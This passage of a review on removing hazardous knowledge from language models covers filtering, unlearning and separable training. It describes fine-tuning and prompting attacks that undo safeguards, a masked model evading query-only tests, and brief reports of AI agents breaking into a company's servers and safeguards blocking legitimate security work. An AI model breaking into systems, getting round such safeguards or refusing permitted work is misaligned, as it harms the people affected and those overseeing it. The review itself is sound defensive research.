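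Model size does not explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues' model is the largest of the three at 6.9 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover with less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, so it should have been the most fragile. A weak filter does not explain the quick recovery in *DETER* either, because its filter caught 99% of medical documents in a labelled test, though it also deleted more harmless documents than medical ones. Glarou and Jaggi's stricter threshold may account for a smaller disagreement. Token replacement lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only about twice as long in Glarou and Jaggi's. Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance missed text against wrongly deleted text, and a similar setting in Glarou and Jaggi's filter would have let 15% of medical documents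 through.

Absolute token counts also depend on details unrelated to safety, such as the optimiser. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and attacked a model of 113 million weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser, undoing the filter took 0.27 million tokens. When they used Muon, a newer optimiser, for both steps, undoing the same filter took 0.13 million. Ratios within one study are therefore more reliable than token counts compared across studies.

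### Judging a deployed model that has no oracle

All these comparisons rely on a twin, a model trained in the same way with or without the target text. The developer of a deployed model does not have a twin. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied whether a developer can recognise good unlearning without one.

In 45 runs, the researchers taught invented facts to nine small open models with between 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, some facts to be forgotten later and others to be kept. For each run, they also trained a reference model, the oracle, on only the facts to keep. They then used various unlearning methods to produce 820 candidate models and checked which tests could tell good candidates from bad ones.

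The usual test compares the candidate's predictions with the oracle's on the wordings used in training. It misled Yang and Yeung even though they had the oracle. When they rephrased the questions, candidates that had passed still retained the forgotten facts, by a margin of 2.82 in log-probability, or a factor of about 17. Retraining the oracle also gave a slightly different model each time, with typical differences of up to 0.93 on the same scale. Equivalence can therefore mean only that an unlearned model is about as close to an oracle as two oracles are to each other.

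Their most successful test without an oracle compares forgotten facts with invented facts that the model never met. For each fact it calculates

Δ = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model

where the base model is the one from before any of the invented facts were taught. Suppose the base model's loss is 8.0 on a forgotten fact and 8.5 on a fact that no model has seen. If the unlearned model's losses are 5.0 and 8.3, Δ is −3.0 for the forgotten fact and −0.2 for the unseen one. The unlearned model still finds the forgotten fact far more familiar than it should. A statistical test rejects a candidate when its forgotten facts consistently rank below the unseen ones.

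This test can reject a candidate only if there are enough unseen facts. With four forgotten and four unseen facts, there are 70 ways to order the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Checking 20 candidates at the usual 5% level requires a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the test could not have rejected even a candidate that had forgotten nothing. It rejected none of the 820. With 16 unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test rejected 498.

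On a separate set of questions, the test rejected the model that retained all the knowledge in all 45 runs and accepted the oracle in 44. But a candidate that passes has not necessarily forgotten, since only 28% of those that passed matched the never-taught state to within 0.93.

Yang and Yeung also tried to certify candidates outright. They retaught the forgotten facts and checked whether the model returned to its state before unlearning, reasoning that lasting damage would prevent this. They required the result to differ by no more than 0.5 and set the same limit on damage to the retained facts. Fixed thresholds that sound strict can fail even the oracle, the model that unlearning aims for, which passed the whole certificate in only 1 of 45 runs. The taught model, retrained on facts it already knew, drifted more than 0.5 from its own starting point in 31.

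They then set the thresholds relative to the oracle's own scores. With these thresholds, they certified 38 candidates in 15 of the runs and made no judgement in the rest, but this again requires the oracle, which a developer lacks. Most of the 38 came from one family of models whose retraining was unusually noisy. When they applied the strictest tolerance to every family, only four candidates remained.

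Yang and Yeung built a deliberately bad model by taking the one that still knew the facts and lowering the scores of the correct answers before output. In 12 of 45 runs, this masked model passed every test that relied only on questioning the model. They note that relearning would catch it, since the masked model regains the facts at once. Tests without fine-tuning are therefore unsuitable for certifying removal, however many questions they contain.

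For hazardous knowledge, two further obstacles seem hard to overcome. The test needs a base model that hasn't yet learned the knowledge, and for a subject learned throughout pretraining, the only such models are early checkpoints that are poor at language in general. The test also assumes that the forgotten facts would be as unfamiliar as invented ones to a model that never learned them. This assumption failed on TOFU, whose invented authors follow patterns predictable enough for the retrained model to guess well, and the test rejected every candidate. Yang and Yeung prove that, under their assumptions, a developer can select well without an oracle only if they can work out the oracle's level of ignorance from what they observe. That is unlikely for virology that a model can infer from the biology it keeps.

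A developer can combine weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger's attack, which fine-tunes on some forgotten facts and tests others, needs only the original and unlearned models, and a large recovery proves that the knowledge survived. The developer can also rehearse the method on a smaller model that has a version trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models partly for this purpose, so a team could unlearn the unfiltered one, attack both in the same way, and measure the gap on questions instead of on loss. Applying the result to a commercial model would depend on how the gap changes with model size, which has been measured for RMU only up to 1.8 billion weights.

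## Removing knowledge by distillation or by separable training

When Lee and colleagues trained a model with random starting weights to copy an oracle's outputs, it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle learned it. A model that starts from random weights has no earlier knowledge to recover, so it can learn only what its teacher's outputs reveal. The developer of a commercial model has no oracle but can make an unlearned model with little compute, so Lee and colleagues also tested an unlearned model as the teacher. Other researchers control where a network stores a subject during training, so that the developer can later delete that part. Both approaches take more compute than a short unlearning run, and their value as a substitute for filtering depends on how much of a new pretraining run they still need.

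### Distilling an unlearned model

Unlearn-and-Distill begins with ordinary unlearning of the trained model, by gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. The developer then trains a second model, with the same architecture and random initial weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on the pretraining corpus. The developer doesn't have to label the corpus, because if the unlearning targeted Korean, for example, the unlearned model makes useless predictions on Korean passages and the second model learns to do the same.

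Lee and colleagues tried this on the models from their oracle experiment. The language models had 100 million weights and the arithmetic models had 300 million. They trained each student for as many steps as the original model, then ran the same 500-step attack on it. Students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

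The student avoids learning the forgotten knowledge only as far as the teacher's outputs hide it. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, where it had also unlearned less cleanly than MaxEnt. Even a teacher that fails the forgotten task may reveal something about it in the probabilities it gives to other answers. In a side test with simple children's stories, the same team unlearned a model's ability to tell stories about trees and distilled that model into a small student, which still relearned the ability easily.

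### Paying for part of the training

Training a student from scratch takes about as long as pretraining. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces this by starting the student partway between the unlearned model and random weights. The developer copies the unlearned model and damages every weight in the copy:

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, and β sets its size. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old model the damage destroys. For example, with β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.20, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.404 at α = 0.2 and 0.212 at α = 0.6. At this β, nearly all the damage comes from shrinking the weights. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old model remains and the method is the same as Unlearn-and-Distill.

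The developer then distils the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy. Lee and colleagues stopped when the copy had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one full pass through the pretraining data. They scored the result by

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forget task after the attack. If the attack brings the unlearned model to 90% accuracy, a filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 70%, the robustness is 0.5. A value of 1 means that UNDO did as well as filtering.

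Increasing α made the model harder to attack, but repairing it took more compute. In the language task the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. The arithmetic task needed α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Weaker settings are less worthwhile, since reaching half of filtering's robustness still took roughly 30% of the compute. These compute figures count only training steps, so they exclude running the teacher on every batch.

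UNDO still did better than the hardened methods in these tasks. With α = 0.6, it outperformed SAM and RepNoise after both 40 and 500 attack steps.

### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

There is much less evidence for WMDP. Here Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion weights that Google had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They lacked the original corpus and the compute for a long distillation run, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of other text, 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining. This was too little to repair heavy damage.

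| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is chance level, so the researchers settled for α = 0.25. Their attacks used seven combinations of data, text length and prior damage to the weights. RepNoise was far more vulnerable when the attacker slightly shrank the weights before fine-tuning. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, in biology and in cybersecurity. But it lowered MMLU by about five points, and SAM and RepNoise offered a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU.

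Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation. That is plausible because α = 0.6 required about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language task. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used. A developer with the original data and enough processors might do much better, but Lee and colleagues' claim of filtering-level robustness rests on the two small models.

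### Whether a classifier would do as well

UNDO's most attractive feature is that it needs few labels, but one critic doubted that this is a real advantage over filtering. An RMU model produces noise on text that resembles its forget set and behaves almost normally on other text. A student that copies it learns nothing useful from the text that resembles the forget set and learns normally from the rest, much as if a classifier had removed the forget-like text. A developer could therefore train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter the corpus.

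The work of O'Brien and colleagues supports this objection. They trained their classifier on only about 0.05% as many documents as their main corpus contained, so people don't have to read a whole corpus to label it.

UNDO's inventors replied that unlearning can target hazards discovered after training. A developer can test the finished model, find a dangerous skill, and adjust the unlearning until the skill stops appearing, before distilling the model into a student. A filter's designer has to predict which text will produce which skill, and can check that prediction only once the next model is trained. The critic answered that the student learns from the model's predictions on the relevant pretraining text, and that the model's answers to test questions show little about those predictions. Adjusting the unlearning would then give no better feedback than adjusting a classifier. Neither side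 had run an experiment to settle this.

The reply is right about timing, but this gives UNDO a smaller advantage than it seems. Once tests show that a model is good at hacking, the developer can write either a forget set for UNDO or a filter for retraining. Both routes require a long training run, so UNDO's advantage is the fraction of the retraining run that it saves.

Filtering fails in one case where unlearning helps, which is when a new model (the student) learns from the predictions of an old one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher knows that a company has data centres in two cities, one of them secret. A filter deletes every sentence about the secret one, but the corpus still contains a harmless sentence naming the other city. Where that name appears, the teacher gives some probability to both cities, so the student learns both. The developer therefore also has to remove the knowledge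 from the teacher. In a preliminary test on children's stories, the inventors found that filtering the text before distillation was ineffective, although it worked better in their language task.

### A retrofit or a new model

Unlearn-and-Distill produces a new model that shares no weights with the old one. UNDO comes close to doing the same when it is applied strongly enough to match filtering. A developer who distils the pretrained model must also repeat the later fine-tuning and safety tests. The developer saves 20–40% of the pretraining steps compared with filtering, but a company that can afford the rest can probably afford a full run.

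The method makes more sense for developers who already plan to distil. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the large model first would add little cost. This protects the new model but leaves the deployed one unchanged. Their main experiments used students the same size as the teacher, so they provide only indirect evidence for the usual case of a smaller student.

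### Reserving part of the network

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a subject in one part of the network while the model is learning it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before pretraining, the developer reserves a small part of every transformer block for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward layer. A classifier sorts the corpus into three groups, which train the network differently:

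- Text on the unwanted subject passes through the whole network, but training discards the gradients for all weights outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from it.
- Text that is clearly harmless passes through with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Text that the classifier is unsure about trains the whole network normally.

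When pretraining ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The original gradient routing method blocked gradients at the activations in some layers. This disturbed the training of other weights and still let some knowledge of the subject into weights outside the reserved part. SGTM calculates every gradient as usual and then discards the unwanted ones.

SGTM's main attraction is that it limits the effect of mislabelled text. When a filter misses a document, training on that document updates parameters throughout the model. Under SGTM, the document mostly updates the parameters already specialised for its subject, even without a mask to restrict the update. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the gradients from unlabelled text in a trained model.

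They also measured how much knowledge escaped, using a model with 64 million weights and children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the unwanted subject, and they deliberately left some of it unlabelled. Their measure is

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, yet after deletion it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, whereas a filter's leakage is 100% by definition. SGTM's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If it kept falling at larger sizes, SGTM would ease the worry that large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses, but models this small are weak evidence about large ones.

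SGTM reduces general ability somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's loss on English was about equal to that of a model trained with a 99% accurate filter and stopped at 80% of its training. In the larger experiment, the drop in general knowledge was equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less compute.

That experiment trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The attacker fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

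| Method | Attack steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM and the strict filter both took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU, but SGTM kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford had found a ratio of only 1.5 for document filtering against RMU. Biology made up 3.7% of the corpus, or about 137 million tokens, so the attacker had to supply two-thirds as much biology as the model saw in pretraining.

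Glarou and Jaggi found in *DETER* that matched loss is a poor guide to what an attacker gains. A generally weaker model may also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early to equalise general ability. SGTM then relearned at the same pace as the weakly filtered model in the later stages.

The models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to be vulnerable, as filtering is, to users who put the missing knowledge in a prompt. SGTM's advantage over filtering is that a single pretraining run gives two models, one with the reserved part for vetted users and one without it for everyone else. But a developer has to choose the subject and reserve part of the model for it before pretraining starts, so SGTM cannot be applied to a model that is already trained.

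### Separate neurons for each source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing the subject in advance. To train these models, called NULLs, the developer divides the corpus into sources, which may be single articles, publishers or groups of documents on one topic. Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each source activates 100 of the sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the source's name. On average, two sources share only 1.25 sinks per layer.

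Training then stores facts in different neurons without any labels. When a fact appears in only one article, the shared neurons learn a little of it each time that article comes up, but training on every other article interferes in between. The article's sinks face far less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, little error remains for the shared neurons to correct. A fact that many articles repeat ends up in the shared neurons. To unlearn an article, the developer stops its sinks from activating, which needs no further training.

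Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia, treating about 6 million articles as separate sources. After they switched off an article's sinks, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others. Its behavior closely matched that of a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent removed both kinds of facts at similar rates.

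To test relearning, they trained another model of the same size on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. They switched off the books' sinks, fine-tuned the model on part of the text and measured its loss on the rest. It relearned at about the same speed as a model that had never read the books. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO lost its protection within 10 steps. An automated search for prompts that elicit the text did no better against the NULLs model than against the retrained one. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0% and a standard model 55.5%.

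NULLs uses no hazard labels during training, so mislabeled hazards cannot affect it at that stage. To remove knowledge later, the developer must identify every source that taught it. Anything those sources share with the rest of the corpus stays in the shared neurons by design. This works for a publisher who wants one book removed, but it works poorly for virology, because textbooks, papers and news reports repeat the same facts. Treating the whole field as one source would help, but only if the developer does so before pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that do not match a predefined source remains an open problem, as does fine-tuning a NULLs model without losing the separation.

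Open-weight release adds another problem, because in these experiments the sinks were inactive but their weights were still in the model. Someone who downloaded it could work out from a source's name which sinks to switch back on, so the developer would have to set those weights to zero before release. Zeroing the sinks for one article does little harm. But the random groups of 100 sinks overlap, so erasing 100 separate articles would zero about 72% of the pool and damage what the model learned from millions of others.

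The same approach works in image generators. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate attention branches for allowed concepts, forbidden concepts and shared qualities such as lighting, then detached the forbidden branch after training. They treated 869 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, as forbidden. When asked for forbidden classes, a model trained on everything produced a recognisable picture 67% of the time, compared with about 0% for the model with the detached branch. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that developers will still need unlearning for concepts they identify only after pretraining.

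### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

Some methods try to give an existing model the separation that SGTM and NULLs build in from the start. Redirection for Erasing Memory, a 2025 method that Shilov and colleagues discuss, moves unwanted knowledge into new neurons added to a finished model. In its inventors' tests, it worked even when they had identified only half the unwanted examples.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to much larger models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small feed-forward networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. For example, each of the 40 layers in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three open-weight models they used, has 256 experts and uses eight per token.

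REX finds the eight experts in each layer that the router picks much more often for hazardous than for general text. It adds copies of them to the model and weakens the originals. In the next round of training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

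REX lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary RMU. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts changed MMLU by less than three points, but they compare the model only before and after the deletion. Compared with the original model, MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, while ordinary RMU left it unchanged. Most of the loss was in biology and health subjects, so REX, too, damages knowledge related to what it removes.

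They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life sciences removed. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology before and after.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
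| REX, experts put back, then deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

In the RMU row, training on harmless text restored most of what RMU had suppressed. This extends the earlier findings on benign fine-tuning to current models with tens of billions of weights.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where REX held up far better than any unlearning method they compared it with. To get that result, the developer keeps the extra experts, puts them back for fine-tuning so that they absorb whatever the model learns about the subject, and deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model does not have those experts, so their position is closer to the third row, where harmless fine-tuning restored 22 to 35 points.

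In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning apparently undid the RMU clean-up but not the effect of deleting the experts. Deletion had left the two models at 62.9% and 64.3% before the clean-up, and fine-tuning brought the cleaned models back to 63.0% and 64.6%. Deletion alone removed only about a third of their margin over chance. Gemma 4, by contrast, stayed well below its level before the clean-up. REX kept more of its effect in cybersecurity, where fine-tuning the released Qwen3.5 raised accuracy from 28.2% to 35.9%, compared with 55.3% for the original model after the same training.

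REX has not yet been shown to handle poorly labelled data as SGTM does. In principle the router should recognise unlabelled hazardous tokens and send them to the extra experts, but the fine-tuning data contained little biology to test this. The fine-tuning was also benign and used a single small learning rate, so it does not show how long REX would withstand an attacker fine-tuning it on virology papers. REX was compared with other unlearning methods but not with a model trained on filtered data, so how closely it matches filtering is unknown.

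## When unlearning is still useful for a deployed model

REX held up best when the developer restored the extra experts for fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. An attacker with a downloaded copy has no reason to do this, so how much unlearning helps after release depends largely on who can change the weights. In a blog post about their filtering study, O'Brien and colleagues call suppression after training "only even plausibly effective" when users reach the model exclusively through interfaces the developer monitors.

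### A hosted model without customer fine-tuning

Unless someone steals the weights of such a model, only the developer can change them. Users therefore cannot fine-tune it, remove directions from its activations or delete weights, the attacks that recovered the most knowledge in tests. When the developer replaces the model with an unlearned version, every user gets that version at once, and users no longer get reliable answers to plain questions on the target subject.

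Unlearning does not stop users who are good at prompting, as the REBEL attack showed.

Hosted models usually have other defences too, which Casper and colleagues describe as a mixture of safety training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of usage rules. Unlearning adds an obstacle behind the classifier, because a request that gets past it still has to draw the knowledge out of the model. Suppose the classifier misses 1 hazardous request in 100 and the unlearned model answers a third of those it receives. If the failures were independent, 1 request in 300 would succeed instead of 1 in 100. They probably are not, since someone who can disguise a request from a classifier may also be good at jailbreaking the model. The attacks described so far targeted unlearned models without a classifier, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

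The developer can also watch for misuse. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because it runs the service itself. The episode is a reason to add another layer of defence and to keep monitoring afterwards.

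### Text that the user supplies

Unlearning can stop a model from using targeted information that appears in its prompt, which filtering cannot do. This matters most for hosted products, where users upload documents and models search the web. In the "open-book" test by O'Brien and colleagues, which put the relevant abstract in the prompt, models that had only been filtered answered well. Circuit-broken models did not, whether or not their training data had also been filtered.

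The two defences therefore cover different gaps, but even together they failed when the team fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract. This is probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstract provided the facts that the filter had kept out. The combination is strongest for hosted models without a fine-tuning service, because users cannot fine-tune them. But a developer whose model trained on unfiltered text can add only circuit breaking, which then has to hide the knowledge left in the weights as well as block supplied text.

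O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the open-book weakness helps an attacker much, because if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person could use the tool without the model. That is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract. It is less convincing for a system that can read many papers, compare their methods and plan experiments, because without the system the person would have to do that work alone. The multiple-choice questions did not test that kind of help.

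Resistance to supplied text also affects legitimate users, which the open-book score does not measure. A vaccine researcher who pastes an abstract into a circuit-broken model and asks about its findings will get the same useless answers as an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for filtering here, because the provider of a hosted, filtered model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses) for trusted users only.

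A developer that keeps the original model can offer it to vetted laboratories and give everyone else the unlearned version. If the developer applied the unlearning through a low-rank adapter, it can do this by switching the adapter off for those laboratories. The ease of undoing unlearning is a serious flaw in an open-weight model, but it is useful when only the developer can undo it.

### A hosted model that customers can fine-tune

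Customers can change the weights of these models by fine-tuning, although the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own machines. Unlearning would protect the base version that other customers use unchanged. It would not reliably protect a version that a customer has fine-tuned, even on harmless data, as Jin and colleagues found with RMU and O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking.

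Such customers may never know what they have done. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a review of open-weight policy, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change. Deliberate attackers can use the same service. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies they cite demonstrated tampering through developers' own fine-tuning interfaces.

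The developer still has more control here than over a downloaded model. It sees the training file, sets the learning rate and number of steps, and holds the finished weights before anyone can use them. It could therefore unlearn the subject again after each customer's job and test the result before deploying it. It could also take the extra steps that gave REX its best results.

Jin and colleagues tested REX only with benign data, however, so their results are weak evidence about a customer who uploads disguised virology papers. Unlearning after every fine-tuning job also adds computation for each customer. It may damage the skills the customer paid for if they are closely related to the forgotten subject, as when a hospital fine-tunes a model on infectious-disease records. Repeat customers would put their models through many rounds of unlearning, which made some methods collapse in Toufikuzzaman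 and colleagues' tests.

Fine-tuning a model can undo unlearning, but it does not alter a classifier that screens requests, because the classifier is a separate program. A classifier is therefore probably more dependable for a fine-tuning service. Unlearning is still worth trying as a backstop if the developer repeats it after each fine-tuning job, but unlearning applied only once, to the base model, gives fine-tuning customers little protection.

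### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change them, and the developer cannot update that copy. The developer can still publish an unlearned version, which will reach people who download the model later or use a service that always loads the latest release. If they do not modify that version, it will not answer plain questions about the unlearned material.

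Correcting the original file of an open-weight model will not affect copies on private machines or models that others have built from it. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across national borders, and report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer or hosting company can make a model harder to find by withdrawing it, but while the old file is still circulating, someone who wants the forgotten knowledge does not need a relearning attack.

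Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example of an older model that remains available after a more cautious release. Moonshot published K3's weights, and the trade site TechInformed reports that, in tests by government agencies, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Moonshot then announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

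The filtered model still did better than its predecessor on this test. By Moonshot's own figures, the filtering limited how much hacking ability the new release added but did not reduce the ability the public already had. The company said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

An unlearned reissue of K3 would have even less effect. People have a reason to move from K3 to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot describes as its most capable model. A reissue would only remove abilities, and the people who most wanted those abilities would be the least likely to switch. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

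Unlearning has a better chance when the developer has trained an open-weight model but not yet published it. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer offers limited access first and adjusts the safeguards before releasing the weights. If a hazard is discovered at that stage, the developer could still apply unlearning before any copies exist. This would deter casual misuse but not an attacker with the data and skill to fine-tune the model, since other teams have undone such defences in tests with at most a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

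Attacking a filtered model is also cheap if one counts only computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run against O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model would take about 10 hours on one high-end processor, or $50 at $5 an hour. They describe this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, although O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood those runs. At the same hourly rate, the 66 steps that undid TAR would cost well under a dollar. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to train a model, which the $50 doesn't cover and which may be the harder part for hazardous biology.

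### Speed and its price

Li and colleagues, who introduced the WMDP benchmark, wrote in 2024 that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use". Later attacks have weakened that case for open-weight models, but unlearning is still practically attractive for hosted ones. It takes a few hundred updates on a finished model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who filters pretraining data may learn that the filter was ineffective only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain from scratch. They also cite a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one implementation of filtering did not work. A developer whose filter failed has a trained model that still contains the knowledge it tried to remove, and unlearning is one of the few changes it can make to the weights before its next pretraining run.

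For a hosted model, the realistic alternative to unlearning is a better classifier, which a developer can deploy without changing the model and withdraw if it blocks too much. Unlearning has an advantage if hazardous requests are hard to recognise from their wording, or if the model might use the knowledge without being asked, as an autonomous agent could. But unlearning changes the model for every user, and may affect how it handles subjects the developer did not think to test.

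Both approaches can obstruct legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified their reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. Those safeguards did not use unlearning, but unlearning would not have helped the investigators either. RMU also damages knowledge of ordinary computer security, and a model that has lost that knowledge cannot help even users the developer recognises as legitimate.

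A developer can correct a classifier's mistake for one customer by changing that customer's permissions. With unlearning, the developer would also have to maintain the original model and decide who may use it. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers. That argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question even for filtering. Removing a narrow field such as pathogen enhancement is easier to justify because few customers need it.

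The other serious risk is false assurance. If a model scores near chance after unlearning, a company might wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone and relax its monitoring, sell fine-tuning without further tests, or publish the weights. It would then be worse off than with no unlearning, because it would have replaced stronger safeguards with a weak one.

### What developers report doing

Public accounts of developers unlearning a released commercial model are hard to find. The nearest candidate is Claude Opus 4.7. According to the technology news site ITPro, Anthropic said that during the model's training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic did not say in that statement how well this worked or what method it used, which could have been filtering, unlearning or a change in later training tasks. It released the model with separate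 safeguards that detect and block high-risk security requests, so it did not rely on the reduction alone.

Examples of filtering are easier to find, though Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro is unusual in giving a before-and-after score. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company also found hacking material in two later stages of training and removed it from both. The stages were mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

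If Moonshot filtered only those stages, the main pretraining corpus may still have contained much text on hacking, which could help explain why the score fell by only 9.5 points. The other likely reason is that Moonshot kept general coding skills, which hacking depends on. Its approach also suggests an option between unlearning and full retraining. A developer that saved a checkpoint from before mid-training could repeat the later stages on cleaner data without repeating the main run. Whether this removes enough would depend on how much the model had already learned by then, and Rathi and Radford's experiments with late filtering are discouraging.

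### Official guidance

Governments and their advisers have treated both methods as partial safeguards. Casper and colleagues compared four earlier reviews of technical safeguards for open-weight models, including one that AISI published in 2025, and found that all four cover training-data curation as well as tamper-resistant training and unlearning. The interim international safety report of 2024 warned that unlearning often fell short of its ideal.

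AISI's more recent *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) is less favourable to changes made after pretraining. It states that fine-tuning can often undo them cheaply, though the effort varies and is not always clear. It calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open weights but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify an open release. The article accompanies the protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, so it is an official interpretation of their results and not independent evidence. Its conclusion about durability rests mainly on protein models, for which the removed data are easy to obtain.

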